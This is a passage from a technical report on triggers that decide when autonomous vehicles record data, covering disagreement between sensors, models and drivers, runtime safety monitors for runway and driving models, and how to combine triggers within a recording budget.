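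The pattern held on two other datasets. In KITTI, 11.2% of pedestrians and 3.8% of cars were found only by the camera detector. In a Waymo dataset, the shares were 14.8% and 5.1%. But these shares depend on the software. With an older, weaker camera detector, the camera-only share of pedestrians in nuScenes was 6.4% instead of 13.7%. An update that improves the camera model could therefore make such disagreement more frequent, even if road conditions stay the same.

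The study leaves out three things that matter for a recorder. It didn't examine weather or light, which vary by scene rather than by object. It counted missed objects but not false detections, which would also produce unmatched objects on a real car. It covered only objects in labelled categories, so it doesn't show how often disagreement reveals something new.

### Comparing models, or one model with itself

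A vehicle can check two models against each other using the same camera. The ensemble spread described earlier as an uncertainty score is one example, but the models can also differ in design or training data.

Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2026), in *BMD-45*, used disagreement between detectors to choose images for labelling. They ran several detectors on about 400,000 images from traffic cameras in Bengaluru. They scored each image by how much the detectors' counts varied for each class of vehicle, and by the largest difference between any two detectors.

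Suppose three detectors count 6, 6 and 5 cars in an image. In the same image, they count 4, 0 and 1 auto-rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common in India. The car counts nearly agree, but the auto-rickshaw counts differ by up to four, which suggests that at least one detector doesn't recognise these vehicles.

Comparing the number of objects each model detects is simpler than matching their boxes, and small shifts in position don't affect the result. However, equal counts can hide a disagreement. If one model detects only the pedestrian on the left and another detects only the pedestrian on the right, both count one. Crowds also raise the disagreement score, since a difference of three is unremarkable among 40 motorcycles. Sharma and colleagues deliberately favoured crowded scenes with small, overlapping vehicles, though they kept some easier ones. This makes sense for collecting difficult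 training images, but a recorder using the same selection rule would fill up at busy junctions.

A single model's output can also disagree with its earlier outputs. If the model tracks a cyclist for two seconds, loses them for three frames and then detects them again, it has probably made an error, unless something blocked the view. The computer can detect this without a second sensor or model. However, this trigger would miss a consistent error, such as labeling a van as a car in every frame.

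Forecasts are easier to check because the actual outcome is known soon afterwards. In the Phoenix case, the computer could have compared each forecast of the pickup's position with its actual position a second later. If the forecasts kept missing in the same direction, the trigger could have fired before the collision. But forecasts also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a driver ahead suddenly turning. This check also can't cover an object that the model never detected, because there is no forecast for it.

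### The driver as a second opinion

A driver can notice things that every sensor model on the car has missed, and shows disagreement with the automated system by taking over from it. While the driver is in control, the computer can run in shadow mode, comparing the driver's actions with what it would have done.

Takeovers are easy to detect but very common. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected data from everyday driving in cars that could assist with steering and speed. They read from the car's internal network whether the assistance was active, filtered out brief switches, and counted each change from assisted to manual driving as a takeover. They found 1,793 takeovers in 162.1 hours of driving by 150 people, or about 11 an hour. At the earlier estimate of 1 gigabyte a second, saving a minute of raw data for each would fill a 2-terabyte disk in about three hours. One configuration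 of the assistance accounts for 96% of the switches in either direction, so the rate may differ in other cars.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict a takeover using only data from before the driver acted. All the models scored close to chance, so a recorder can't rely on predicting takeovers.

Many takeovers, such as those before a motorway exit, are unrelated to any error. Drivers and planners also differ in style. In a talk transcribed as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, noted that a car can approach an obstacle fast and brake late, or brake earlier for a smoother ride. If the driver does one and the software would have done the other, both choices may be safe.

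One way to remove such cases is for the computer to test whether the software's planned path would have come too close to other road users, whose actual movements are in the buffer. This assumes that they would have moved the same way if the car had followed the plan, which is reasonable for a second or two.

In *Data Filtering Method for Intelligent Vehicle Shared Autonomy*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2022) built a trigger that compares the driver's speed or steering with the commands of an autopilot running in the background. An autopilot plans several seconds ahead, but a driver's plans are unknown, so they used only the autopilot's next command at each moment and joined these commands into ten-second sequences.

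The two sequences may have the same shape at slightly different times. Dynamic time warping allows for this by stretching them to find the best match. If the driver's values are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and the autopilot's are *b*₁ to *b*ₘ, pairing *a*ᵢ with *b*ⱼ costs (*a*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)². Every value needs at least one partner, the pairs must stay in order, and the ends of the sequences must match. The computer can find the lowest total cost, *G*(*n*, *m*), step by step:

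*G*(*i*, *j*) = (*a*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)² + min{*G*(*i* − 1, *j*), *G*(*i*, *j* − 1), *G*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1)}

Suppose the driver's steering angles are 0, 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0 degrees, and the autopilot makes the same turn one step earlier, with 0, 10, 20, 10, 0 and 0. Comparing them moment by moment gives a total squared difference of 400, but the warped cost is 0. If the autopilot instead steers equally far in the opposite direction, the warped cost is 1,200. A trigger with a warped-cost threshold between 0 and 1,200 would ignore the difference in timing but fire on the opposite turn.

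That tolerance is risky for braking. If the autopilot slows down exactly as the driver does but three seconds later, the time-warped difference between them can still be close to zero, as long as both manoeuvres fit inside the window. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 42 metres in those three seconds. Engineers can avoid this by limiting how far apart in time two paired values may be.

Gao and colleagues set the threshold one standard deviation above the average cost. In a normal distribution, about 16% of values lie above that point, and they assumed that the autopilot mishandles about 15% of driving situations. In five tests totalling 1,426 seconds, the trigger kept 216 seconds, or 15%. That share therefore reflects the choice of threshold more than the autopilot's performance. The paper reports that the trigger reduced recording by an average of 75%, which is lower than the pooled figure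 of 85% because the average gives two short tests the same weight as three long ones. Gao and colleagues also estimate that the trigger records 307 gigabytes an hour less than one based on momentary differences.

The study didn't measure how many clips showed an autopilot error or a new condition. In the car-following tests, the driver switched driving styles at random to create disagreement. Those tests show that the trigger can detect a change of style, a harmless difference that engineers would want to exclude.

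### Tesla's triggers

Tesla has combined comparisons between sensors, models and drivers in a system that Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, described in a 2021 conference talk. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* reports that the fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), some checked for inconsistencies between cameras, or between the cameras and the radar. Others checked for specific situations, such as tunnel entry or exit, or a car with something on its roof.

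Engineers installed a new detection network on customers' cars in shadow mode and compared its output with that of the older network and the radar, and with the driver's behaviour. They corrected the errors they found, added data, retrained the network and repeated the process, seven times in all. The final dataset had a million ten-second videos, or about 2,800 hours.

An audience member asked whether Tesla could automate writing triggers. Karpathy doubted it, saying that general triggers "will not correctly represent the error modes" and that a person has to realise that tunnels are a problem. Someone has to think of the condition before writing a tunnel trigger, as with a rule in an operational design domain, but a mismatch between camera and radar can reveal a problem that nobody has listed.

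By the time of the talk, however, Tesla had begun shipping cars without radar. Karpathy said that the vision system had become a hundred times better than the radar, and that the radar was starting to add noise. Removing the radar may have been good for driving, but those cars could no longer run a camera–radar trigger.

codecompass00's *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* summarises a Tesla patent that describes another kind of trigger. Small classifiers take the internal features of the main network as input, and each detects one thing, such as a shopping cart or a tunnel exit. Because the main network has already processed the image, a classifier needs little computation and few training examples. Engineers can add one without changing the driving software, and the car can leave the tunnel classifier off until its map shows a tunnel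 ahead.

Tesla has since switched to a single network that turns camera images and other inputs directly into steering and acceleration, although it can also report the objects it detects. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy still listed explicit triggers and small networks for specific scenarios among the ways to collect data, along with constantly comparing the model's predictions with what happened. He gave no rates of false triggers or missed conditions.

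The carmaker Rivian has said less about its methods. Its chief executive said in December 2025 that a "carefully designed data policy" identifies interesting events across the fleet (Fortune, 2025). Rivian says its cars send "pre-tagged instances" to its servers for training.

### When both sources fail together

Disagreement between two sources reveals fewer failures when both often fail on the same object. For example, if two detectors each miss an unfamiliar object 10% of the time and their failures are independent, then in 100 encounters, on average, both miss it once and exactly one misses it 18 times. Disagreement therefore reveals 18 of the 19 cases in which at least one detector fails.

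Now suppose that both fail together in 8 encounters out of 100. Each detector still misses 10, but only 2 of those are its own, so disagreement exposes 4 of 12 cases. If *m* is each detector's miss rate and *c* is the rate at which both miss, the exposed share is

2(*m* − *c*) / (2*m* − *c*)

Testing each detector separately would not reveal the difference, because each has the same miss rate in both examples. Engineers might even see the drop from 18 recordings to 4 as an improvement, although the number of objects that both detectors miss has risen from 1 to 8.

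The results from Cao and colleagues show the same effect in real data. The camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed about 21% of objects, but both missed 31.2%. Disagreement could therefore expose about half of the objects that at least one detector missed, instead of 70%. Distance explains some of this, since both detectors do badly far away, but within every distance band they still failed together more often than independence predicts. Within 10 metres, both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with an expected 2.9%.

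In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described two chips in each car that run copies of the same networks and check each other to protect against hardware faults. But if both copies receive the same image of an unfamiliar object, they will normally make the same mistake and therefore agree.

Two sources are more likely to fail separately if they measure different things and learned from different examples. A driver and a camera both depend on visible light, so low sun can dazzle both, whereas a lidar supplies its own light. But if engineers trained the camera and lidar detectors on the same list of categories, and crates aren't on it, both may miss a crate even though the laser beams hit it. It would be more useful to check whether the raw lidar points show anything solid where the camera model reports open road. This check could detect the crate without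 recognising it, although steam and spray could also trigger it.

Engineers can test a pair of sources by staging unfamiliar objects and counting how often both miss the same one, and by counting how often the two disagree for no useful reason on ordinary drives. The best second detector may be a less accurate one that misses different objects from the main detector. Suppose the main detector misses 10 of 100 unfamiliar objects, and a second one misses 20 but shares only 2 of those misses. Comparing them would expose 8 of the main detector's 10 errors, while a more accurate second detector that shared 8 of the misses would expose only 2. The less accurate detector would also trigger 18 recordings in which it alone missed the object, but each of those would still show an unfamiliar object.

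## Which triggers do best on the same data?

No kind of trigger does best in every direct comparison. The ranking depends on whether the goal is to detect errors, unfamiliar images or dangerous plans. Most of these studies test safety monitors, which reject a model's output when something looks wrong, but a recorder could use the same signals.

### Three monitors on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues built a monitor for each of their three kinds of threat and tested all of them on the same images. A small object detector, YOLOv5-n, looked for the runway in single images from landings. About 64% of the original training images lay inside the stated operational design domain (ODD). The researchers trained the detector on 6,410 of these, covering 22 runways, and validated it on another 1,458, covering five other runways.

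The monitors work in series, so an image that fails one check goes no further:

1. The landing-cone check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits in the ODD.
2. The image-property check calculates the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than a set quantile, such as 1%, of the training images. Dario and colleagues adapted this check from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*.
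3. The box check runs after the detector. For each runway found, it takes the numbers from the detector's last internal layer. The researchers had collected the same numbers for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups, and drawn a box around each group by noting the lowest and highest value of every number. The check rejects a detection that lies outside all the boxes.

False triggers add up across checks. If four independent checks each reject 1% of ordinary images, together they reject 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. With 10-second windows, that is 14 false triggers an hour instead of 3.6. To keep the total at 1%, each check could reject only about 0.25%. The total is lower if the checks tend to reject the same images. Entropy and edge checks might do so, since an image with few edges often has low entropy too.

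The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box whose IoU with the true one was below 0.7. The researchers scored the monitors with three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). Let *f*(*x*) be the detector's output for image *x*, let *y* be the correct output, and let *m*(*x*) be 1 if the monitor rejects the image and 0 if it accepts it. Over *n* images:

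- safety gain, SG = (number of images with *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* and *m*(*x*) = 1) / *n*
- residual hazard, RH = (number of images with *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* and *m*(*x*) = 0) / *n*
- availability cost, AC = (number of images with *f*(*x*) = *y* and *m*(*x*) = 1) / *n*

Safety gain (SG) is the share of all images on which the monitor rejects an incorrect output, residual hazard (RH) is the share on which it accepts an incorrect output, and availability cost (AC) is the share on which it rejects a correct one. SG and RH add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor, which was 20.2%. For a trigger meant to find errors, recall is SG / (SG + RH) and precision is SG / (SG + AC).

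The table gives the three measures as percentages of all images, with precision calculated from them.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Landing cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| Landing cone and image properties | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21 |
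| Landing cone and box | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27 |
| Image properties and box | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Only the box check was clearly better than chance at finding the detector's errors. A monitor that rejected images at random would have a precision of about 20%, the detector's error rate, and the landing-cone and image-property checks were hardly better. The detector was wrong on 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside it.

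The three monitors together gain 9.7 points, while their separate gains add up to 12.7. Dario and colleagues consider these figures nearly equal and conclude that the monitors complement each other. Three monitors that caught errors independently would have gained about 10.2 points. The monitors therefore don't all catch the same errors, but a random monitor would also have added to the total. The combined monitors stop about half of the errors and reject 39% of the images that the detector got right, which the researchers consider too many for a safety-critical system.

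All these images are synthetic. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) provides some evidence from flight tests on real aircraft that monitoring the ODD can support both performance and safety.

### The same monitors on damaged images

The researchers then made 15 damaged versions of the test set, using five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The position and attitude data stayed the same, so the landing-cone check could not respond to any of the corruptions. It receives no weather data, so it would miss even the fog, which the written ODD excludes.

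The table gives the results for the other two monitors as percentages of all images, at mild, medium and strong corruption.

| Corruption | Detector wrong | Errors stopped by image properties | Errors stopped by box | Errors stopped by either | Correct outputs rejected by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28 / 45 / 61 | 24 / 45 / 61 | 7 / 13 / 20 | 25 / 45 / 61 | 59 / 54 / 40 |
| Defocus blur | 25 / 42 / 62 | 7 / 42 / 62 | 6 / 9 / 13 | 11 / 42 / 62 | 32 / 58 / 38 |
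| Fog | 24 / 26 / 29 | 9 / 20 / 28 | 5 / 6 / 8 | 12 / 21 / 28 | 35 / 60 / 67 |
| Frosted blur | 27 / 39 / 41 | 5 / 6 / 28 | 5 / 6 / 8 | 9 / 11 / 31 | 22 / 21 / 46 |
| Noise | 32 / 60 / 82 | 32 / 60 / 82 | 4 / 4 / 5 | 32 / 60 / 82 | 68 / 40 / 18 |

The image-property check stopped virtually every error on noisy images, but only because it rejected virtually every noisy image. The main type of damage it missed was frosted blur. At medium strength, this blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the check rejected 19% of the images, the same share as for undamaged images. The blur probably scrambles the detail without changing any of the four properties enough to trigger a rejection.

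The box check missed most errors of every kind. Under strong noise the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the check stopped errors on only 5%. One likely reason is that the check needs a detection. If noise hides the runway completely and the detector finds nothing, there are no numbers to compare with the boxes.

The box check was the most precise on normal images, but the ranking reversed on damaged images, where the whole image had changed and the image-property check stopped far more errors. This reversal is better evidence that the two checks are suited to different conditions than the combined score is.

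### Does the planned path match the stated reason?

Some newer driving models output a short explanation with each planned path. For example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 might output positions for the next 6.4 seconds, with the explanation that it will change lanes because the car ahead is slow. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested monitors that fire when the path doesn't match the stated manoeuvre. These are disagreement triggers in which both judgements come from the same model.

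The data consist of 150 plans collected in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Human annotators accepted the explanation in 100 cases. Most of the rejected explanations misdescribed the scene, for instance by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. The comparison uses the 100 accepted cases, nine with an unsafe path and 91 with a safe one.

The best consistency monitor uses a second AI model as a judge. The judge receives the explanation, the path, and the path's distance from the centre of the lane. Without the lane data, a judge can mistake following a bend for a swerve. A simpler rule-based monitor matches phrases in the explanation with labels for the car's motion. Two other monitors do not use the explanation. A time-headway monitor fires if another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds, and SelfOracle fires when an autoencoder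 rebuilds the camera image poorly.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with lane data, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | Not timed |
| Same, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Same, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Same, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| Consistency without lane data, four judges | 5–6 | 28–44 | 0.09–27 s |
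| Rule-based | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Time headway | 4 | 33 | Not timed |
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | Not timed |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | Not timed |

Nine unsafe cases are too few to show much. The monitor flagged seven of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 40% to 97%. The time-headway monitor flagged four, which gives an interval of about 14% to 79%. Even if those four were all among the seven, the two monitors would differ on only three cases. If each monitor were equally likely to be the one that flagged such a case, the same monitor would flag all three a quarter of the time. The seven-to-none lead over the variational autoencoder is much harder to explain by chance.

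Results were similar on a further 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes. The lane-aware monitor flagged seven to ten of them, depending on the judge, but no longer did better than the version without lane data. The rule-based and time-headway monitors each flagged four, and the autoencoders one or two. Yu and colleagues picked these scenes by hand and included no safe paths, so this test can't measure how often the monitors raise false alarms.

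The 91 safe cases are more informative. The consistency monitor flagged 20% of them even with the best judge. If that rate held on the road, one check every 10 seconds would produce about 71 false triggers an hour. However, the researchers chose the scenes for variety rather than to represent ordinary driving.

A vehicle would also have no annotators to remove unsound explanations. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths among the original 150 plans came with such an explanation, so the comparison left them out. Two of the remaining nine unsafe paths matched their explanations, so even a perfect consistency monitor would not flag them.

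### Comparisons on recorded driving

On recorded driving data, monitors trained on labelled failures have generally predicted errors better than novelty scores have. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested several monitors for VAD, a model that plans a car's path for the next three seconds. A plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or if it introduced a collision. VAD's plans failed in 31% of 5,119 nuScenes frames.

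Two novelty scores had areas under the ROC curve of 0.500 and 0.526, about the same as guessing. A small network trained to predict failures from the planner's internal features reached 0.844. Another reached 0.900 using only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. Rejecting the 20% of frames that this second network rated riskiest lowered the failure rate among the rest to 17%, so about 89% of the rejected frames were failures. Adding the planner's internal features did not improve the second network.

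Developers could try this trigger first, because it needs only the car's speed and planned path, which every car already has. But the definition of failure favours it, because the researchers use the planned path to calculate the distance from the driver's path. They therefore also tested plans that would pass within a metre of another road user, where the trigger's area was only 0.703, against 0.705 for the internal features. For errors in the car's final heading, the driving command alone reached 0.795. This is mainly because such errors are more common in turns, so a recorder with that trigger would save many ordinary turns.

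Novelty did better on another task, drawing a map of the lanes from camera images. The best novelty score reached 0.729, compared with 0.780 for a network trained on internal features and 0.825 for one given only the finished map. The monitors rank in the same order as for the planner, but here the novelty score is well above chance.

The lidar tests by Yatbaz and colleagues produced the same ranking. The distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames scored 0.617, compared with 0.704 for their trained monitor. Both studies tested the monitors on the same kind of driving they had learned from, so the results show which signals predict familiar errors. A novelty score might do better when a vehicle first encounters snow.

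Monitors that relied on simple descriptions of the scene did poorly in a test with the same three measures as the runway experiment. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained monitors to predict a detector's errors from weather, road type, time of day and image qualities such as contrast. They used BDD100K road images and concluded that two standard classifiers were no better than a random monitor. Their own monitor, which learns readable rules, had an availability cost of only 1.4%, but its safety gain was just 1.8% and it left a residual hazard of 39.7%. It stopped none of the errors in a second test, which was limited to missed cars that could lead to a collision.

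Those results need some caution because the monitors may not all have been tested on the same set of errors. Safety gain plus residual hazard should be the same for every monitor on the same images, but in the first test the sum ranges from 0.40 to 0.47.

**Watching forecasts over time.** A trigger can also add up weak evidence from several moments. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitored the errors of models that forecast where other road users will go. A method called CUSUM keeps a running score:

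*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln[*g*(*e*ₜ) / *h*(*e*ₜ)])

Here *e*ₜ is the latest forecast error, *h* is the distribution of errors in normal driving, and *g* is the distribution after conditions have changed. An error twice as likely under *g* as under *h* adds 0.69 to the score. With a threshold of 3, five such errors in a row would fire the trigger, but a single one would not.

Guo and Su's version of CUSUM uses separate error distributions for easy and difficult traffic. They tested it on recorded paths from three datasets, altering each path from a known moment onward. With one forecasting model, it reached an area under the curve of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for ordinary CUSUM and 0.78 and 0.48 for two likelihood-based scores. Each check took 5.1 milliseconds, compared with 38.7 for an ensemble and 29.4 for Monte Carlo dropout.

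These areas assume that the monitor is given a description of what errors will look like after the change, which isn't available for novel conditions. Without that information, in a separate test, the area fell from 0.95 to 0.895 and the average delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 time steps. In the main test, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.11 because altered moments were rare. Even the best method in this comparison would produce many false triggers if it had to catch most changes.

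### An early case for using two signals

Oh, Lee and colleagues in Seoul showed in *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving* (2021) that uncertainty and anomaly detection find different kinds of abnormal driving. They introduced the R3 Driving Dataset, which has 42,400 frames of normal driving and about 20,000 frames of abnormal driving. The abnormal frames came from 369 situations that drivers staged on a test site, including swerving, straddling two lanes and nearly hitting another car.

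One network predicted the driver's steering and acceleration and estimated its uncertainty. An autoencoder reconstructed a description of the car and up to five vehicles around it. Neither used camera images. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for epistemic uncertainty calculated over five frames and for reconstruction error from one frame, as Oh and colleagues recommend.

| Situation | Epistemic uncertainty | Reconstruction error |
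|---|---|---|
| Unstable driving, straight road | 0.843 | 0.363 |
| Unstable driving, crossroads | 0.901 | 0.227 |
| Near-collision, straight road | 0.647 | 0.778 |
| Near-collision, crossroads | 0.788 | 0.835 |
| Dangerous lane change | 0.746 | 0.827 |
| Dangerous overtaking | 0.783 | 0.850 |

Epistemic uncertainty worked better when the recording car moved strangely, and reconstruction error worked better when the danger involved the vehicles around it. Reconstruction error was worse than guessing at detecting unstable driving. Aleatoric uncertainty did badly almost throughout. Oh and colleagues advise using epistemic uncertainty and reconstruction error together, but they didn't test a combined trigger, so they don't show how many false firings it would produce. The tests also used swerves staged by a human driver, which are quite different from a perception model's first encounter with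 an unknown object.

### From rejecting outputs to recording data

When a safety monitor fires falsely, the vehicle loses a correct output. A landing system may lose its guidance, or a car may ask the driver to take over for no reason. A recorder doesn't change the output, so a false firing only uses storage and review time.

The 1/(*K* + 1) rule given earlier for recorders also works for safety monitors, where *K* is the number of false firings that are as bad as one miss. If ten needless takeovers are as bad as one undetected error, a safety monitor should fire when the probability of an error is above 9%. If 1,000 wasted clips are as bad as one missed condition, a recorder should fire when the probability of an unusual condition is above 0.1%. A lower threshold can be right for a recorder even when both devices use the same score.

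Yu and colleagues reach the same view from their results. At the strictest setting, 77% to 88% of the lane-aware monitor's alarms were real mismatches between path and explanation, but the monitor found only 27% to 42% of all such mismatches. At the loosest setting, it found at least 92% of them, with a precision of 30% to 45%. They consider the strict setting suitable for triggering a major response such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the loose one only for a minor response such as logging the plan for review. Requiring two flags in a row had a similar effect to a stricter threshold. With one judge, it raised precision from 58% to 88% and cut recall from 88% to 60%, a trade-off that suits a fallback better than a recording.

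A recorder can also take longer to check a plan. DeepSeek takes 3.75 seconds per check, which is too slow to stop a plan the car has begun to carry out, but a 30-second buffer would still hold the whole scene. Each plan covers 6.4 seconds, so the next check could begin before the last plan ended. But the researchers queried DeepSeek over a network, so a car would need a connection or enough computing power on board to run it.

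Whether a firing is false depends on the goal, as with the chequered car. In medium fog, the image-property check flagged 79% of the runway images, and the detector had handled three-quarters of those correctly. As a safety monitor, the check therefore discarded correct outputs on 59% of all images, but if it had been used to record fog, all its flags would have been correct. A recorder should also let the detector process every image, including those an earlier check would have rejected, so that reviewers can see whether the detector's output was correct.

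How far to loosen the threshold depends on how long the trigger runs. An airliner at 140 knots crosses the landing cone in about 75 seconds, so it may be able to record every approach in full and use the monitors only to decide which approaches people review first. A car may drive for hours, and with a false-positive rate of 19% on undamaged images, the image-property check would trigger falsely about 68 times an hour.

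A trigger's firing rate can also jump when the vehicle moves to a new kind of road. The improved steering monitor by Xu and Sankar fired falsely about 20 times an hour on ordinary driving. On eight minutes of highway footage from another dataset, it fired at a rate of about 450 times an hour. Its lane estimator relied on a yellow centre line that those roads lacked. A safety monitor with that fault would be unusable there. For a recorder, the first few clips would be useful because they show that the software depends on yellow lines, but the next several hundred would show the same thing.

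## How should triggers be combined within a recording budget?

Each kind of trigger misses conditions that another can catch, so a recorder usually runs several. It then needs a rule for deciding whether to record based on which triggers fire, and a way to divide limited storage and review time among them.

### Any, several or all

The simplest rule is to record whenever any trigger fires. This misses fewer events than a single trigger would, but it also records every trigger's false alarms. Recording only when all triggers fire removes most false alarms but misses far more events. A recorder can also require a minimum number of triggers to fire, such as two out of four.

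The table shows these rules for four invented triggers, each with 60% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on 10-second windows. Their errors are assumed to be independent.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 97% | 3.9% | 14 an hour |
| At least two | 82% | 0.059% | One in 5 hours |
| At least three | 48% | 0.0004% | One in 700 hours |
| All four | 13% | 0.000001% | One in 280,000 hours |

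The two-of-four rule catches more than any single trigger and fires falsely about a seventeenth as often, but these results depend heavily on the triggers being independent. If two of the invented triggers always fired falsely on the same windows, the rule would produce about 3.6 false triggers an hour instead of one every five hours. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for finding outliers in past data, also uses a two-of-four rule, and two of its indicators, a distance score and a reconstruction error, often rise together. Besides using its formula, *VSCOUT* therefore checks the combined rate on normal data.

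Dependence matters less for the any-of rule. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that the combined false-positive rate always lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of the rates, which is between 1% and 4% for the invented triggers. In the paper's test, the best single detector caught 46 of 49 cases, the best pair caught 48, and a third detector added none. Because the thresholds stayed the same as detectors were added, even the gain from the second detector brought more false alarms.

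*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compared the any-of and all-of rules using the same two monitors on robots that stack blocks, fold a rope and push a chair. One monitor fires on unfamiliar camera images, and the other fires when the robot's possible next actions vary widely. With one method of setting the thresholds, the all-of rule caught 72% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 16% of successful ones. The any-of rule caught 98% of failed runs but raised false alarms on 82% of successful ones. The paper uses the all-of rule because robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes. Many of those scenes would still be worth recording if the goal is to capture new conditions.

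Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, made the opposite choice for a similar problem. Their monitor fires if either the current image or the predicted result of the robot's next action suggests failure. On one robot model, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm) was 0.770, compared with 0.808 for the earlier monitor, which needs both signals. But its first alarm came a third of the way through a failed run on average, compared with four-fifths for the earlier monitor, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. Unlike a robot that has to stop in time, a recorder can wait for the second signal if its buffer covers the whole event.

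*From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which tests monitors for language models, concludes that any-of rules help when monitors miss different things, and all-of rules help when their false alarms differ. For a recorder, an any-of rule therefore suits triggers aimed at different conditions, and an all-of rule suits several signs of the same condition. Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner (2026) describe an all-of rule called "Brake + Dark" in *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training*. It fires when the accelerometer registers braking and the front camera's image has low average brightness. They showed that a small on-board computer can run it, but did not measure how many useful clips it would collect.

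### A cheap trigger followed by a costlier check

A two-stage trigger applies a sensitive rule that needs little compute to every window, then runs a more compute-intensive check on the windows that pass. Suppose the first rule has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, or 18 false triggers an hour. If the check keeps 90% of the real events it receives and 2% of the false triggers, the overall recall is 85.5%, with one false trigger about every three hours.

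Running the second trigger only on windows where the first fires gives the same result as running both on every window and requiring both to fire, but it needs much less computation. DeepSeek took 3.75 seconds per check in the tests by Yu and colleagues. At that speed, 18 checks per hour of driving take just over a minute, while checking all 360 windows would take 22.5 minutes. The buffer has to hold each window until its check finishes.

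When a check follows a low-compute rule, engineers should set the rule looser than they would if it worked alone, because the check can remove false triggers but cannot restore windows the rule discarded. The yaw-rate classifier by Sudweeks is such a check, but it also discarded some real near-crashes.

Particle physicists have long used two trigger stages. CMS, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, observes far more proton collisions than it can store. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), its electronics cut 40 million events a second to 100,000, taking 3.8 microseconds for each decision. *The CMS trigger system* (2016) describes a second stage, in which software examined the remaining events more closely and kept an average of 400 a second.

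### Sharing a fixed number of clips

Suppose a fleet can store and review *B* clips a week. Each trigger *i* gets *n*ᵢ of these clips and uses them for its highest-scoring windows. Let *F*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) be the expected number of finds, meaning clips that contain something the engineers were looking for. Each extra clip usually adds fewer expected finds than the one before because its score is lower. The slope *F*ᵢ′(*n*ᵢ) is the expected number of finds added by the trigger's last clip.

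If one trigger's last clip has a 5% chance of being a find and another trigger's next clip has a 20% chance, swapping them gains 0.15 finds on average. Such swaps stop helping only when the yields are equal:

*F*₁′(*n*₁) = *F*₂′(*n*₂) = … = λ, with *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … = *B*

A trigger whose very first clip would yield less than λ gets no clips.

In an invented example, triggers A, B and C find 3√*n*, 2√*n* and √*n* events in *n* clips, and no two find the same event. The yield of the last clip is *a*/(2√*n*), where *a* is 3, 2 or 1. Setting this equal to the same value λ for all three triggers gives *n* = *a*²/(4λ²), so the best allotments are in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1. With 140 clips, that means 90 for A, 40 for B and 10 for C.

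| Split of 140 clips | Finds | Yield of the last clip from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| All to A | About 35 | 0.13, –, – |
| 47, 47 and 46 | About 41 | 0.22, 0.15, 0.07 |
| 90, 40 and 10 | About 44 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 |

Giving the whole recording budget to A, the best trigger, loses about nine finds. A's last 50 clips add only about seven finds, while giving those 50 clips to B and C would add about 16.

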